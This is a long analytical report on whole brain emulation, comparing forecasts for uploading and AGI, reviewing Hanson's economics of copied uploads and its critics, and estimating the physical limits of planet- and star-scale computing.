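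The Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median forecast of November 2073 in October 2025, based on 173 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution runs from January 2042 to 2207, a 165-year range that suggests great uncertainty. The question closes in 2100 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300, so most participants can't expect to be alive when Metaculus scores it.

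Neuroscientists give later dates. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Most had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference, and 33 were specialists in how brains store memories. Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of a species. The emulation's responses had to be indistinguishable from those of the original brain.

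| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These medians of the individual answers look more precise than they are. Participants had to pick from a list whose options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory specialists replied. The invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people replied because they were keen on emulation.

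The answers are also hard to reconcile with another part of the survey. Participants gave a median probability of 62 per cent that, in theory, an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memories could be made from a complete map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells. Without recordings from that individual, the median was 40 per cent. Someone who sees a 62 per cent chance that emulation is possible even in theory shouldn't be 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200. Perhaps many participants assumed emulation was possible when they answered the date questions. If so, their dates are too early as unconditional forecasts.

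Maximilian Schons is more optimistic than the typical neuroscientist. In his essay for Asimov Press, he finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. djbinder quotes his more specific estimate of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. Schons allows another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could move the human date to the end of the century. djbinder broadly agrees with the dates but thinks they describe a generic brain model with fixed connections. An upload that kept a person's character and could learn would presumably take longer.

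Kurzweil gives the earliest date, 2029, but for AGI rather than mind uploading. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he reached it by extrapolating technology trends until computers could emulate a brain. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he estimated $10^{16}$ synaptic events a second, with about 1,000 calculations for each, or $10^{19}$ calculations per second in total. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure in FLOP/s. He thought $10^{16}$ calculations per second would be enough to match what each brain region does without copying all its parts. Computers passed that level some time ago and nobody has an emulation, so his hardware trend was a poor guide to when one would arrive. His 2029 date still looks reasonable for AGI, but hardly anyone now expects AGI to come from modelling brain regions.

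### Setting the dates beside those for AGI

Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier, and they have been moving closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put AGI in the 2030s. It also cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before. A real change in the outlook could explain part of that shift, but its size also suggests that the answers were never very firm.

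Metaculus's 2026 question list gave a median forecast of November 2030 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters. Another copy, dated 26 July 2026, gives October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the median would be later. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

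| Forecast | Event | Early end | Median | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI | March 2028 (25%) | November 2030 | October 2036 (75%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Not given | 2047 | Not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | Not given | 2050 | Not given |
| Schons | Human emulation | Not given | Late 2040s (best guess) | 20 to 50 years later |
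| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation, if ever | 2053 (25%) | 2064 | 2080 (75%) |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Human emulation | January 2042 (25%) | November 2073 | 2207 (75%) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | Human emulation | 2075 (10%) | 2125 | 2200 (90%) |

On Metaculus, the middle half of the distribution for AGI ends in October 2036, more than five years before the middle half for emulation begins. The tails overlap, because some forecasters expect AGI after 2042 and others expect emulation before then. The date by which the neuroscientists give a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation is a quarter of a century after even the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI.

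Combining the slowest AI forecasts with the fastest uploading forecasts puts emulation before AGI. The institute's date for AGI is 2050, slightly later than Schons's date of the late 2040s for emulation. It would be odd to believe both forecasts, though, because Schons's faster route to a mouse connectome relies on AI to trace the neurons, and AI could do most of the world's office work without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

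Defining the AI milestone differently can also make the forecasts overlap. Sarma and colleagues report that the AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines better at every task gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. That is only nine years before the neuroscientists' median for a human emulation. But full automation also requires employers to install the machines, and uploading would not count as having come first just because they were slow to do so. All these forecasts also lack a track record, since AGI forecasters have almost no resolved questions to check their accuracy against.

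### Why two dates do not give an order

The arrival dates of AGI and emulation are related, so the probability that emulation comes first can't be calculated from just the separate distributions for the two dates.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, 2050 or 2070, and emulation in 2040, 2060 or 2080, with each date having a one in three chance. (These numbers are invented.) If the dates have nothing to do with each other, there are nine equally likely pairs. Emulation is first in three of them, 2040 with 2050, 2040 with 2070, and 2060 with 2070, so its chance is 33 per cent. But the same dates can also pair up like this:

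| AGI arrives | Emulation, if AGI speeds it up | Emulation, if the two compete for money |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 2080 |
| 2050 | 2060 | 2040 |
| 2070 | 2080 | 2060 |

In the middle column, emulation always follows AGI by ten years, so it has no chance of being first. In the last column, where early success in AI deprives brain research of funding, emulation is first in two out of three futures. A forecaster asked only for the two dates would give the same answers in all of these cases.

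The middle column is probably closer to the truth. djbinder thinks emulation is decades away without AGI but could arrive within several years of AGI, perhaps in little more than one. Researchers would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain, and a smarter AI can't make neurons mature much faster. Brain research might also bring AGI forward, which would be another link between the two dates. The two fields also compete for funding, but most of the money already goes to AI.

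A catastrophe creates a different kind of link. It was by far the most common obstacle to digital minds that Caviola and Saad's participants mentioned. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that stops both technologies for good, and that otherwise both arrive eventually. Each then has a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. Someone who treated these as separate risks would calculate

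$$P(\text{AGI never}) \times P(\text{emulation arrives}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

and add 16 percentage points to uploads-first for futures in which emulation arrives and AGI never does. The true figure is zero, because the same disaster prevents both. A ban on all advanced computing would have much the same effect.

Asking forecasters directly which will come first avoids the problem, because they can take the links between emulation and AGI into account. Many Metaculus forecasters appear to have done so. One group gives emulation a 25 per cent chance of arriving by January 2042, while another gives it about a 1 per cent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If both are roughly right, then in nearly all scenarios where emulation arrives by that date, it comes after AGI.

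The scenario's first claim requires uploading to arrive before superintelligence, but not necessarily before AGI. The closest question, also on Metaculus, is *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecast was 1 per cent in November 2025, with 76 forecasters, and 4.5 per cent in the 2026 copy of the question list, with 85. In a group this small, a few people can change the forecast substantially.

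Five years may also be more time than uploaders would get. On the same list, 357 forecasters give a median of 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The site's median for weak AGI is September 2027. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, and the general AI question includes a robotics requirement that could delay its resolution. Still, these forecasters seem to expect little or no gap between full AGI and superintelligence. But they give a one in four chance that superintelligence will take more than 117 months (almost ten years) from weak AGI. djbinder's fastest schedule would easily fit into that time, but it assumes help from a superintelligence, so uploading before one exists would have to take longer.

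## How an uploaded population would grow and who would join it

Most forecasters expect the first upload to arrive late, but a large population of uploads could soon follow. An upload is data, so anyone with enough hardware can copy it. Hanson worked out the economics of this in his 1994 essay and, in much more detail, in *The Age of Em* (2016). Both assume that no AI can do the same jobs for less.

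### From one scan to a workforce

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, and the copy will have to start from scratch. If she has no strong feelings about having a double, she will agree as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what the copy can earn. When wages are high, the copy can borrow the money for her own hardware and repay it out of her fees.

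The same goes for the next copy. Each new copy lowers the going rate a little, and she stops copying herself only when pay falls to the lowest income at which she still thinks another copy is worth making. Most uploads might refuse to multiply on those terms, but wages would still fall if a few were willing and couldn't agree to limit their numbers. In the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the previous ones are out of work, and a large share of those with work are copies of the same woman.

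A profession that no upload has trained for stays free of competition from uploads only for a while. If it pays well, investors can lend an upload the money to study it, then make many copies of her once she qualifies. Like software, training is expensive the first time and almost free after that. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly every kind of job.

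Pay can't fall below the cost of running the hardware, because a copy who earns less can't stay switched on. Few people alive today would work for so little, but investors would copy those who would, and after enough rounds of copying, their copies would make up most of the workforce. Hanson describes this as Darwinian evolution. It would be much faster than the biological kind, since a copy needs no childhood and starts out with exactly her parent's values. He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who spend money on skills or rest that pay for themselves would do better in the long run.

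Hanson's 2012 conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies every morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure with two hours of work a day, but plumbing takes up 2,000 of the 2,022 hours that he and his copies experience each day, or 99 per cent.

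### Why the economy might double every month

Factories can already double the stock of machines in a few weeks to a few months, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. The economy grows far more slowly because new machines need workers, and people take about twenty years to raise and train. A standard formula for output shows how much this matters:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

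Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines and buildings), $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. According to Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so $\alpha$ is about one-third. Doubling $K$ alone multiplies output by $2^{1/3}$, a gain of only 26 per cent. But if factories can also make workers, $L$ can double along with $K$, and output doubles. Economists call this an AK model, because output becomes a fixed multiple of capital. The economy can then grow as fast as factories can make more factories and workers.

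*The Age of Em* estimates that speed from existing equipment. According to a passage in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce machines equal to their own in quantity and value. Another passage, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, describes a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in 33 days.

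Hanson's other estimate comes from history. He divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

| Era | Doubling time | Compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times faster |

If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, its doubling time should be between

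$$\frac{15 \text{ years}}{250} \approx 3 \text{ weeks} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{15 \text{ years}}{60} = 3 \text{ months}$$

IEEE Spectrum and the book both give the economy's doubling time as a week to a month. One week is too fast for Hanson's figures, since it would require growth to speed up nearly 800 times. The book settles on one month, which is within the corrected range. At that rate the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

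The historical estimate relies on only two transitions, and nobody measured world output during either. One contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had modelled such data and thought the data so poor that sophisticated mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. Hanson (2000) himself wrote in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a much faster era. The argument from factories is better because it includes a mechanism, but its examples, printers and machine shops, are easy cases. Uploads need advanced chips, and a chip factory currently takes years to build, so the upload population couldn't double every month until someone found a much quicker way to make chips.

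### Migration by copying and migration by choice

Suppose engineers scan one volunteer and the number of copies doubles every month. After 33 months there are 8.6 billion copies, more than all the people now alive. Most human minds are then in computers, and most work happens there, but only one person has moved. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagines trillions of copies of a few hundred people, while everybody else keeps their bodies and lives on investments.

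An uploaded population could grow by copying a few volunteers, given some investors and a country that allows it. This could happen without any public decision, and opponents would have to stop it nearly everywhere. IEEE Spectrum argues that without "global and draconian enforcement" the profits from cheap uploaded workers would create a black market.

In migration by choice, most living people decide to give up their bodies and move into computers. Only this is a migration of existing people, and it is what most readers of Moravec or Egan probably have in mind. It is also far more expensive. If $S$ is the price of a scan, $n$ the number of uploads made from it and $H$ the hardware for one upload, each upload costs

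$$\frac{S}{n} + H$$

The lowest estimate for scanning a human brain was $4 billion, or $4 per copy if one volunteer is copied a billion times. People who upload for their own sake would each need a separate scan at the full price. Scanning half of the world's population would then cost $1.6 × 10^{19}$ dollars, or about 160,000 years of world output. If the price fell a millionfold, to $4,000, the total would be $16 trillion, which the world could afford over a decade or two.

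People who migrate by choice would also have trouble finding work. Hanson expects the earliest uploads to have a lasting advantage, since they would have more experience and a proven record, and an employer could copy one of them instead of hiring an untested newcomer. Latecomers would have to live on savings. Migration by copying might help them, because shares and land should gain value as the economy grows.

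If cheaper AI came first, it would remove the business case for migration by copying. Migration by choice could still happen, because people would want to survive their own deaths.

### How many uploads present computers could run

The largest possible number of uploads, $N$, is the available computing $C$ divided by what one upload needs, $c$:

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

The middle estimate for $c$ was 20,000 H100 chips for an upload at human speed. For $C$, the AI 2027 forecast, which draws on chip factory capacity, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 18 million H100s.

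| End of | AI chips (H100 equivalents) | Uploads on every chip | Uploads on 1 per cent of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

The number of chips per upload could be half or double the middle estimate, so the number of uploads that could run in 2027 ranges from 2,500 to 10,000. Even 10,000 is only the population of a small town, and running that many would require switching off every AI system in the world. The 20,000 chips needed for one upload could instead run one or two thousand copies of a large language model.

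Growing from 5,000 uploads to eight billion takes between 20 and 21 doublings. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, that would take less than two years. The stock of chips in the table doubles about every ten months, and at that rate it would take about 17 years. So a population of billions is at least conceivable by the middle of the century, if somebody has an upload to copy by then, chip production keeps growing as fast as it does now, and somebody finds the copies worth paying for.

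### What an hour would cost and who would pay

Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) asks for the largest number of people who will upload in any five-year period. In November 2025 the forecast, from 52 forecasters, was 82,500, which is about the number of babies born worldwide every five and a half hours. These forecasters evidently don't expect a mass migration this century, but the question resolves in 2100, so the forecast doesn't rule out a later one.

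Price is one likely reason. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters estimated that an hour of experience for the first whole human brain emulation would cost about $13,500, if and when one is successfully emulated. By November, with 41 forecasters, the estimate was $7,620, and the middle half of the distribution ran from $138 to $381,000. The November figure is close to what today's hardware would cost. Renting 20,000 chips costs about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per hour of experience if the emulation runs at five times human speed.

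At $7,620 an hour, a year of life costs about $67 million, and an employer would do better to hire a human professional at $200 an hour. Hanson's lawyer therefore couldn't start multiplying as soon as the technology worked. The price would first have to fall by a factor of about 40 to match that professional, and of nearly 400 to compete with someone on $20 an hour.

People with less money could cut their computing costs by running slowly, but they would still have to pay for storage. Alexander gives an example in which a year at human speed costs $100 and an upload has $10 in savings, invested at 1 per cent. The interest is ten cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of human speed indefinitely, so the upload would experience about one week every twenty years. The example leaves out storage. An upload that can learn takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and at a typical cloud price of $20 per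 terabyte per month, keeping the file costs $840,000 a year even if nobody ever runs it.

Many people would refuse at any price because they think the upload would be somebody else. The scan destroys the brain, so in their view they would be agreeing to die. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Asked whether an ideal whole brain emulation would be a real revival, with continuity of experience, 73 per cent at least leaned towards yes and 23 per cent towards no.

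These respondents should be among the easiest people to persuade, yet nearly a quarter of them leaned against it. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey in which only about half of cryonicists, people who favour freezing the dead for later revival, thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers are more sceptical. In the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, 40 per cent said that going through a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, is death, and 35 per cent said that it is survival. Support for uploading is presumably lower, because a philosopher could accept survival as a flesh-and-blood replica and still doubt that a computer can carry a mind.

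Successful uploads wouldn't settle the argument over whether people survive uploading. One of the respondents pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, whether or not the original had survived. Public opinion might still shift once people could talk to uploaded relatives, but with a population of 82,500, most families wouldn't have one.

The first people to upload may be those with little to lose. Hanson suggests that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, because legal permission to dissect their brains could be easier to get. Dying people who can pay would come next, as in Egan's fictional 2045. A healthy forty-year-old has good reason to wait, with decades in which scans could become cheaper and better tested.

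### Caplan's and Alexander's objections

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, calls monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in *The Age of Em*. On Econlib he lists obstacles such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources and good locations, and adds that if uploads are bad at any essential task, humans will have to do it at their usual pace. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people overcame the obstacles that delayed both. He also thinks the first city or country to remove its obstacles might dominate the world, which gives places a strong incentive to remove them.

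Caplan replies on Econlib (2016) that growth this fast meets new bottlenecks at an accelerating rate, so clearing the present ones isn't enough. He allows a 1 per cent chance that uploads will emerge within a century. If they do, he considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that they lead to monthly doubling.

One in a million is hard to defend, since growth has already sped up 60-fold once in the past few centuries, but Caplan's main point doesn't require that much confidence. If any essential input takes a year to double, the economy can't double in a month, however many engineers work on the problem. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the economy's annual growth rate, which would make it double about every seven and a half years. At that rate, an upload population would take about 155 years to grow from 5,000 to eight billion. If it doubled every year, it would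 take 21 years. Migration by copying therefore needs much faster growth than Caplan thinks plausible, but not as fast as Hanson's monthly doubling.

Caplan also argues that employers would choose to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and then treat the copies as slaves. In that case, according to Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he thinks at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong. Hanson answers that workers have always varied. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. As for slavery, according to Overcoming Bias, most people in history haven't been slaves, and threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. Caplan counters that the research behind the claim about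 pain studied workers who were free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, built him a bomb quickly.

Caplan has the stronger argument. An upload can't leave a computer that somebody else controls, so an employer can learn little from evidence about free workers about what coercion could achieve. The dispute matters a great deal to anyone thinking of uploading by choice, but it doesn't affect whether migration by copying could happen, since both men expect a small and unusual group to supply nearly all the copies.

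People who stay biological have reason to worry too. Hanson hopes uploads will treat them as we treat retirees, whose property we respect partly because our own depends on the same laws. Caplan replies that uploads would live through thousands of years in one of ours. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, he puts the risk at about 40 per cent per calendar year. That implies about a hundred upload generations a year:

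$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

Hanson doesn't dispute the calculation, and says he offered only a reasonable hope, with few guarantees. But the 0.5 per cent figure is an illustration, and Caplan himself thinks docile uploads would pose no threat.

Alexander likes the book but thinks Hanson stops too soon in considering how employers might alter uploads' minds. Hanson expects engineers to be able to make small adjustments, such as suppressing an upload's sex drive. Alexander suggests that employers could also give every worker the equivalent of a stimulant that acts only on the useful parts of the brain, and take control of the worker's reward centre so that the worker would never want to think about anything except the task at hand. He sees this as a step towards an economy that keeps growing with nobody in it to benefit, where automated companies make batteries for the trucks of other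 automated companies.

In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly all the book's main claims and disagrees only on side topics. Elsewhere Hanson calls scenarios of extreme submission and overwork implausible. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* attributes such fears to how non-economists tend to imagine for-profit firms, including that they will drug workers into submission. That may explain the fear, but it doesn't show that firms would hold back. Hanson's own account of wages depends on competition removing whatever is unprofitable, which would include a worker's wandering attention. If Alexander is right, many of the resulting workers would no longer have the character of the person scanned. By this report's definition they would no longer be uploads, so even migration by copying would have produced a population of something other than uploads.

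### What a virtual society needs from the physical world

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's review, asked what the uploads would produce. Hanson replied in the comments on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For uploads, that means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. The leading industries of a virtual society would therefore be building and running data centres.

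Power would be the largest constraint at first. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 needed to run one upload would use 14 megawatts, about 700,000 times as much as a living brain. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, which would run 250,000 uploads if nobody else used any electricity.

Hanson's scenario depends on far better hardware. In 1994 he assumed nanomechanical computers, which no one has built, and estimated that an upload running 260 times faster than a human would use 16 watts. The H100s need more than 200 million times as much energy per hour of experience. Even so, a billion of Hanson's uploads in one high-rise would use 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to shed all of it as heat. Hanson does say that his crowded tower would need enough power and cooling.

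Fast uploads would also care where their machines stood. People notice delays of about a tenth of a second, and an upload with a speed-up of $k$ would notice delays $k$ times shorter. Since a signal has to travel there and back at no more than the speed of light, the greatest distance for a normal conversation is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{15{,}000 \text{ km}}{k}$$

Uploads running at human speed could talk without noticeable delay across most of the Earth. Hanson estimates that this range shrinks to about 1,000 kilometres for uploads running 16 times faster, about 60 kilometres at 256 times, and one metre at 16 million times. He therefore expects uploads to crowd into a few dense cities, with the fastest and richest in the centre, where power and cooling would be hardest to supply.

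Uploads would depend on machines that need repair. Hanson guesses that about 20 per cent of their work would be physical, done through robot bodies. They might eventually manage without biological humans, but they would still need copper, spare parts and trucks. Waiting for deliveries would be miserable for a fast upload, because at a speed-up of 1,000, a part that takes a week to arrive takes 19 years of the upload's life.

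Uploads would also have to defend their hardware. Backups protect an upload against the loss of one machine if another is free to run the copy, but not against an enemy who destroys every data centre. An upload that had retired to a thousandth of human speed would be especially exposed, because 33 hours of war would feel like two minutes. Theft might be worse than destruction, because a thief could turn one stolen copy into millions and force them to work in secret. Hanson therefore expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid. Some might prefer a robot body with a skull that destroys its contents if anyone breaks in.

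Ownership of the machines could matter more than any of this. A landlord today can evict a tenant, who then looks for somewhere else to live. An upload evicted from its hardware stops. IEEE Spectrum lists several positions that uploads might be in, depending on local politics:

- illegal residents without papers
- the legal property of whoever made or owns them
- free people who rent their hardware and face eviction if they don't pay
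- free people in debt, whose creditors can repossess them

At the start, biological humans would own nearly everything, including the data centres. Caplan concludes that they would be in charge, as shareholders are of a company. Hanson asks how much control shareholders of a public company have. Either way, an upload that depended on a stranger's computer would be at that stranger's mercy.

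## How much computing a planet or a star could support

An uploaded population that kept growing would eventually run out of room for data centres, and so would an AI that always had a use for more computing. Moravec's idea of turning dead matter into mind would allow further growth, because nearly all of Earth's matter lies unused beneath the surface. During the 1990s, people on a mailing list called Extropians, among others, tried to estimate how much computing a planet could do. One widely quoted estimate is more than ten billion billion times the combined capacity of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

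### Where the planet-sized figures come from

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, explains that a civilisation of software minds would have a reason to want such a machine, because its members would compete for computing and so benefit from a larger supply. He cites Moravec on the advantages of living as software, where a mind takes fewer resources to sustain, can redesign itself more easily, and improves whenever its computer does.

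A widely quoted estimate from Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) is that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. That would be enough for about $10^{23}$ uploads if each needed the $10^{19}$ FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human-scale model. Bostrom presents his estimate as cautious because it assumes only mechanisms that people already understand.

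He took it from Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), a manuscript that Bradbury kept revising until 2000. Bradbury warns on the first page that nobody has peer reviewed the manuscript, and asks readers to believe it only if they can convince themselves that it is accurate.

Bostrom also mentions a design by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would carry out $10^{21}$ instructions per second, not counting its cooling and power supply. Reaching $10^{42}$ would take $10^{21}$ such cubes, which would fill a million cubic kilometres, or only about a millionth of Earth's volume.

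Physics allows far more than that. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics. A system with average energy $E$ needs at least a time $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change from one distinguishable state to another, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The most operations it can do per second is therefore

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

A kilogram of matter, with energy $E = mc^2$, could perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Reaching that limit would require turning all of the kilogram into energy, and Lloyd compares the resulting computer's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

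He also gives a figure for matter that stays intact. A kilogram holds about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed $10^{15}$ times per second, the total would be $10^{40}$ operations per second. Sandberg takes a similar speed limit from Moravec. Above $10^{15}$ changes per second, each change involves more energy than a chemical bond can hold, so a molecular computer starts to break up.

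Power and heat rule out a hundred-kilogram computer that matches Bostrom's planetary one, even though Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter implies that a hundred kilograms would be enough matter. Lloyd calculates that if his one-kilogram machine made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting those errors alone would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

### Counting uploads by the watt

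Power is therefore a better starting point than mass. Running one upload on 20,000 of today's chips would take 14 megawatts, compared with 20 watts for a living brain.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bit erasures per joule. They assume that an 8-bit floating-point operation takes ten erasures, which gives $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule, about three million times what chips achieve now. At that efficiency, an upload that needs $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s would use roughly half a watt, or a few watts if its model needs more precise numbers.

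Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of $5.5 \times 10^{10}$ watts. The table shows how many uploads could run at human speed on that power, on all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and on all the light of the Sun.

| Power source | Watts | Uploads on today's chips (14 MW) | Uploads at a brain's efficiency (20 W) | Uploads near the Landauer limit (0.5 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
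| Data centres, 2025 | $5.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 4,000 | 2.8 billion | 110 billion |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 12 billion | $8.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| The whole Sun | $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{26}$ |

Each step down the table increases the available energy, first by a factor of about 3 million and then by about 2 billion. Each step to the right increases efficiency, first by a factor of 700,000 to match the brain and then by another factor of 40 to reach the Landauer limit.

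As the top row shows, if computers were as efficient as brains, the power that data centres already use would run 2.8 billion uploads, or about a third of humanity. Present chips are far less efficient. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold. Even then, an upload would use 70 kilowatts, and the same data centres would run 800,000. Any further gain would need a different kind of chip.

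They also think better software could let the same amount of computing do about $10^{13}$ times as much. Little of this gain would help uploads, because most of it would come from AI learning more efficiently. An upload has to reproduce the processes of a particular brain, whether or not they are efficient. So as software improves, the power needed to run one upload should be able to run more and more AI.

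Their estimates for energy are factors of about $10^5$ on Earth and another $10^9$ in space. The product is smaller than the table's, partly because they suppose that AI chips get only 10 to 30 per cent of the electricity. The table's middle row is more extreme, since collecting all the sunlight would leave Earth's surface dark. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and their team nevertheless calculate that computing, at its current growth rate, would need more than Earth's total power input in about a century.

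### Why a solid planet would overheat

Bostrom's figure can now face the test that Bradbury recommended. At temperature $T$ the Landauer limit is $kT\ln 2$ per bit, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, a warm day, that is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If each of the $10^{42}$ operations erases one bit, the planet needs

$$10^{42} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 3 \times 10^{21} \text{ watts}$$

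This is about 17,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and it assumes perfect efficiency. Drexler's cubes would need much more power. *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), a mailing-list post about Bradbury's design, mentions a one-cubic-centimetre nanocomputer that draws 100,000 watts. At that rate, $10^{21}$ cubes would draw $10^{26}$ watts, a quarter of the Sun's output.

Suppose fusion reactors supply the power. All of it ends up as heat, and a planet in space can lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. A hotter surface radiates more, in proportion to $T^4$, but heat also makes each erasure more expensive. The planet settles at the temperature where the two sides balance:

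$$10^{42}\,kT\ln 2 = \sigma A T^4$$

Here $A$ is the surface area and $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. A planet the size of Earth would settle at about 6,900 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Bostrom specified a large planet, and one the size of Jupiter would settle at about 1,400 K. That is still too hot, since Sandberg puts the limit for molecular machinery at around 1,000 K and says that nanomechanical gears may begin to fail at 600 K.

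If Earth's surface stays at 300 K, it can radiate about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ watts, enough for $8 \times 10^{37}$ bit erasures per second. Bostrom's figure is 12,000 times higher. This heat limit is close to the power Earth receives from sunlight, because a planet warms up until it radiates as much as it absorbs. Fusion reactors would therefore add little to the computing a cool, solid Earth could support.

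The inside of a solid planet would also be mostly useless for computing. Brain tissue gives off about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, so a layer 3 centimetres deep across Earth's whole surface would use up the entire heat allowance.

Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* turns this around and asks how large a solid computer can be before it melts. If it gives off $P$ watts per cubic metre and cools only through its surface, its greatest radius is

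$$R = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

He allows the sphere a temperature of 3,600 K, about as much as any molecular matter can take. If it produced as much heat per unit volume as a brain, it could then have a radius of up to 2 kilometres. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a density he bases on computer processors, the limit is 29 centimetres.

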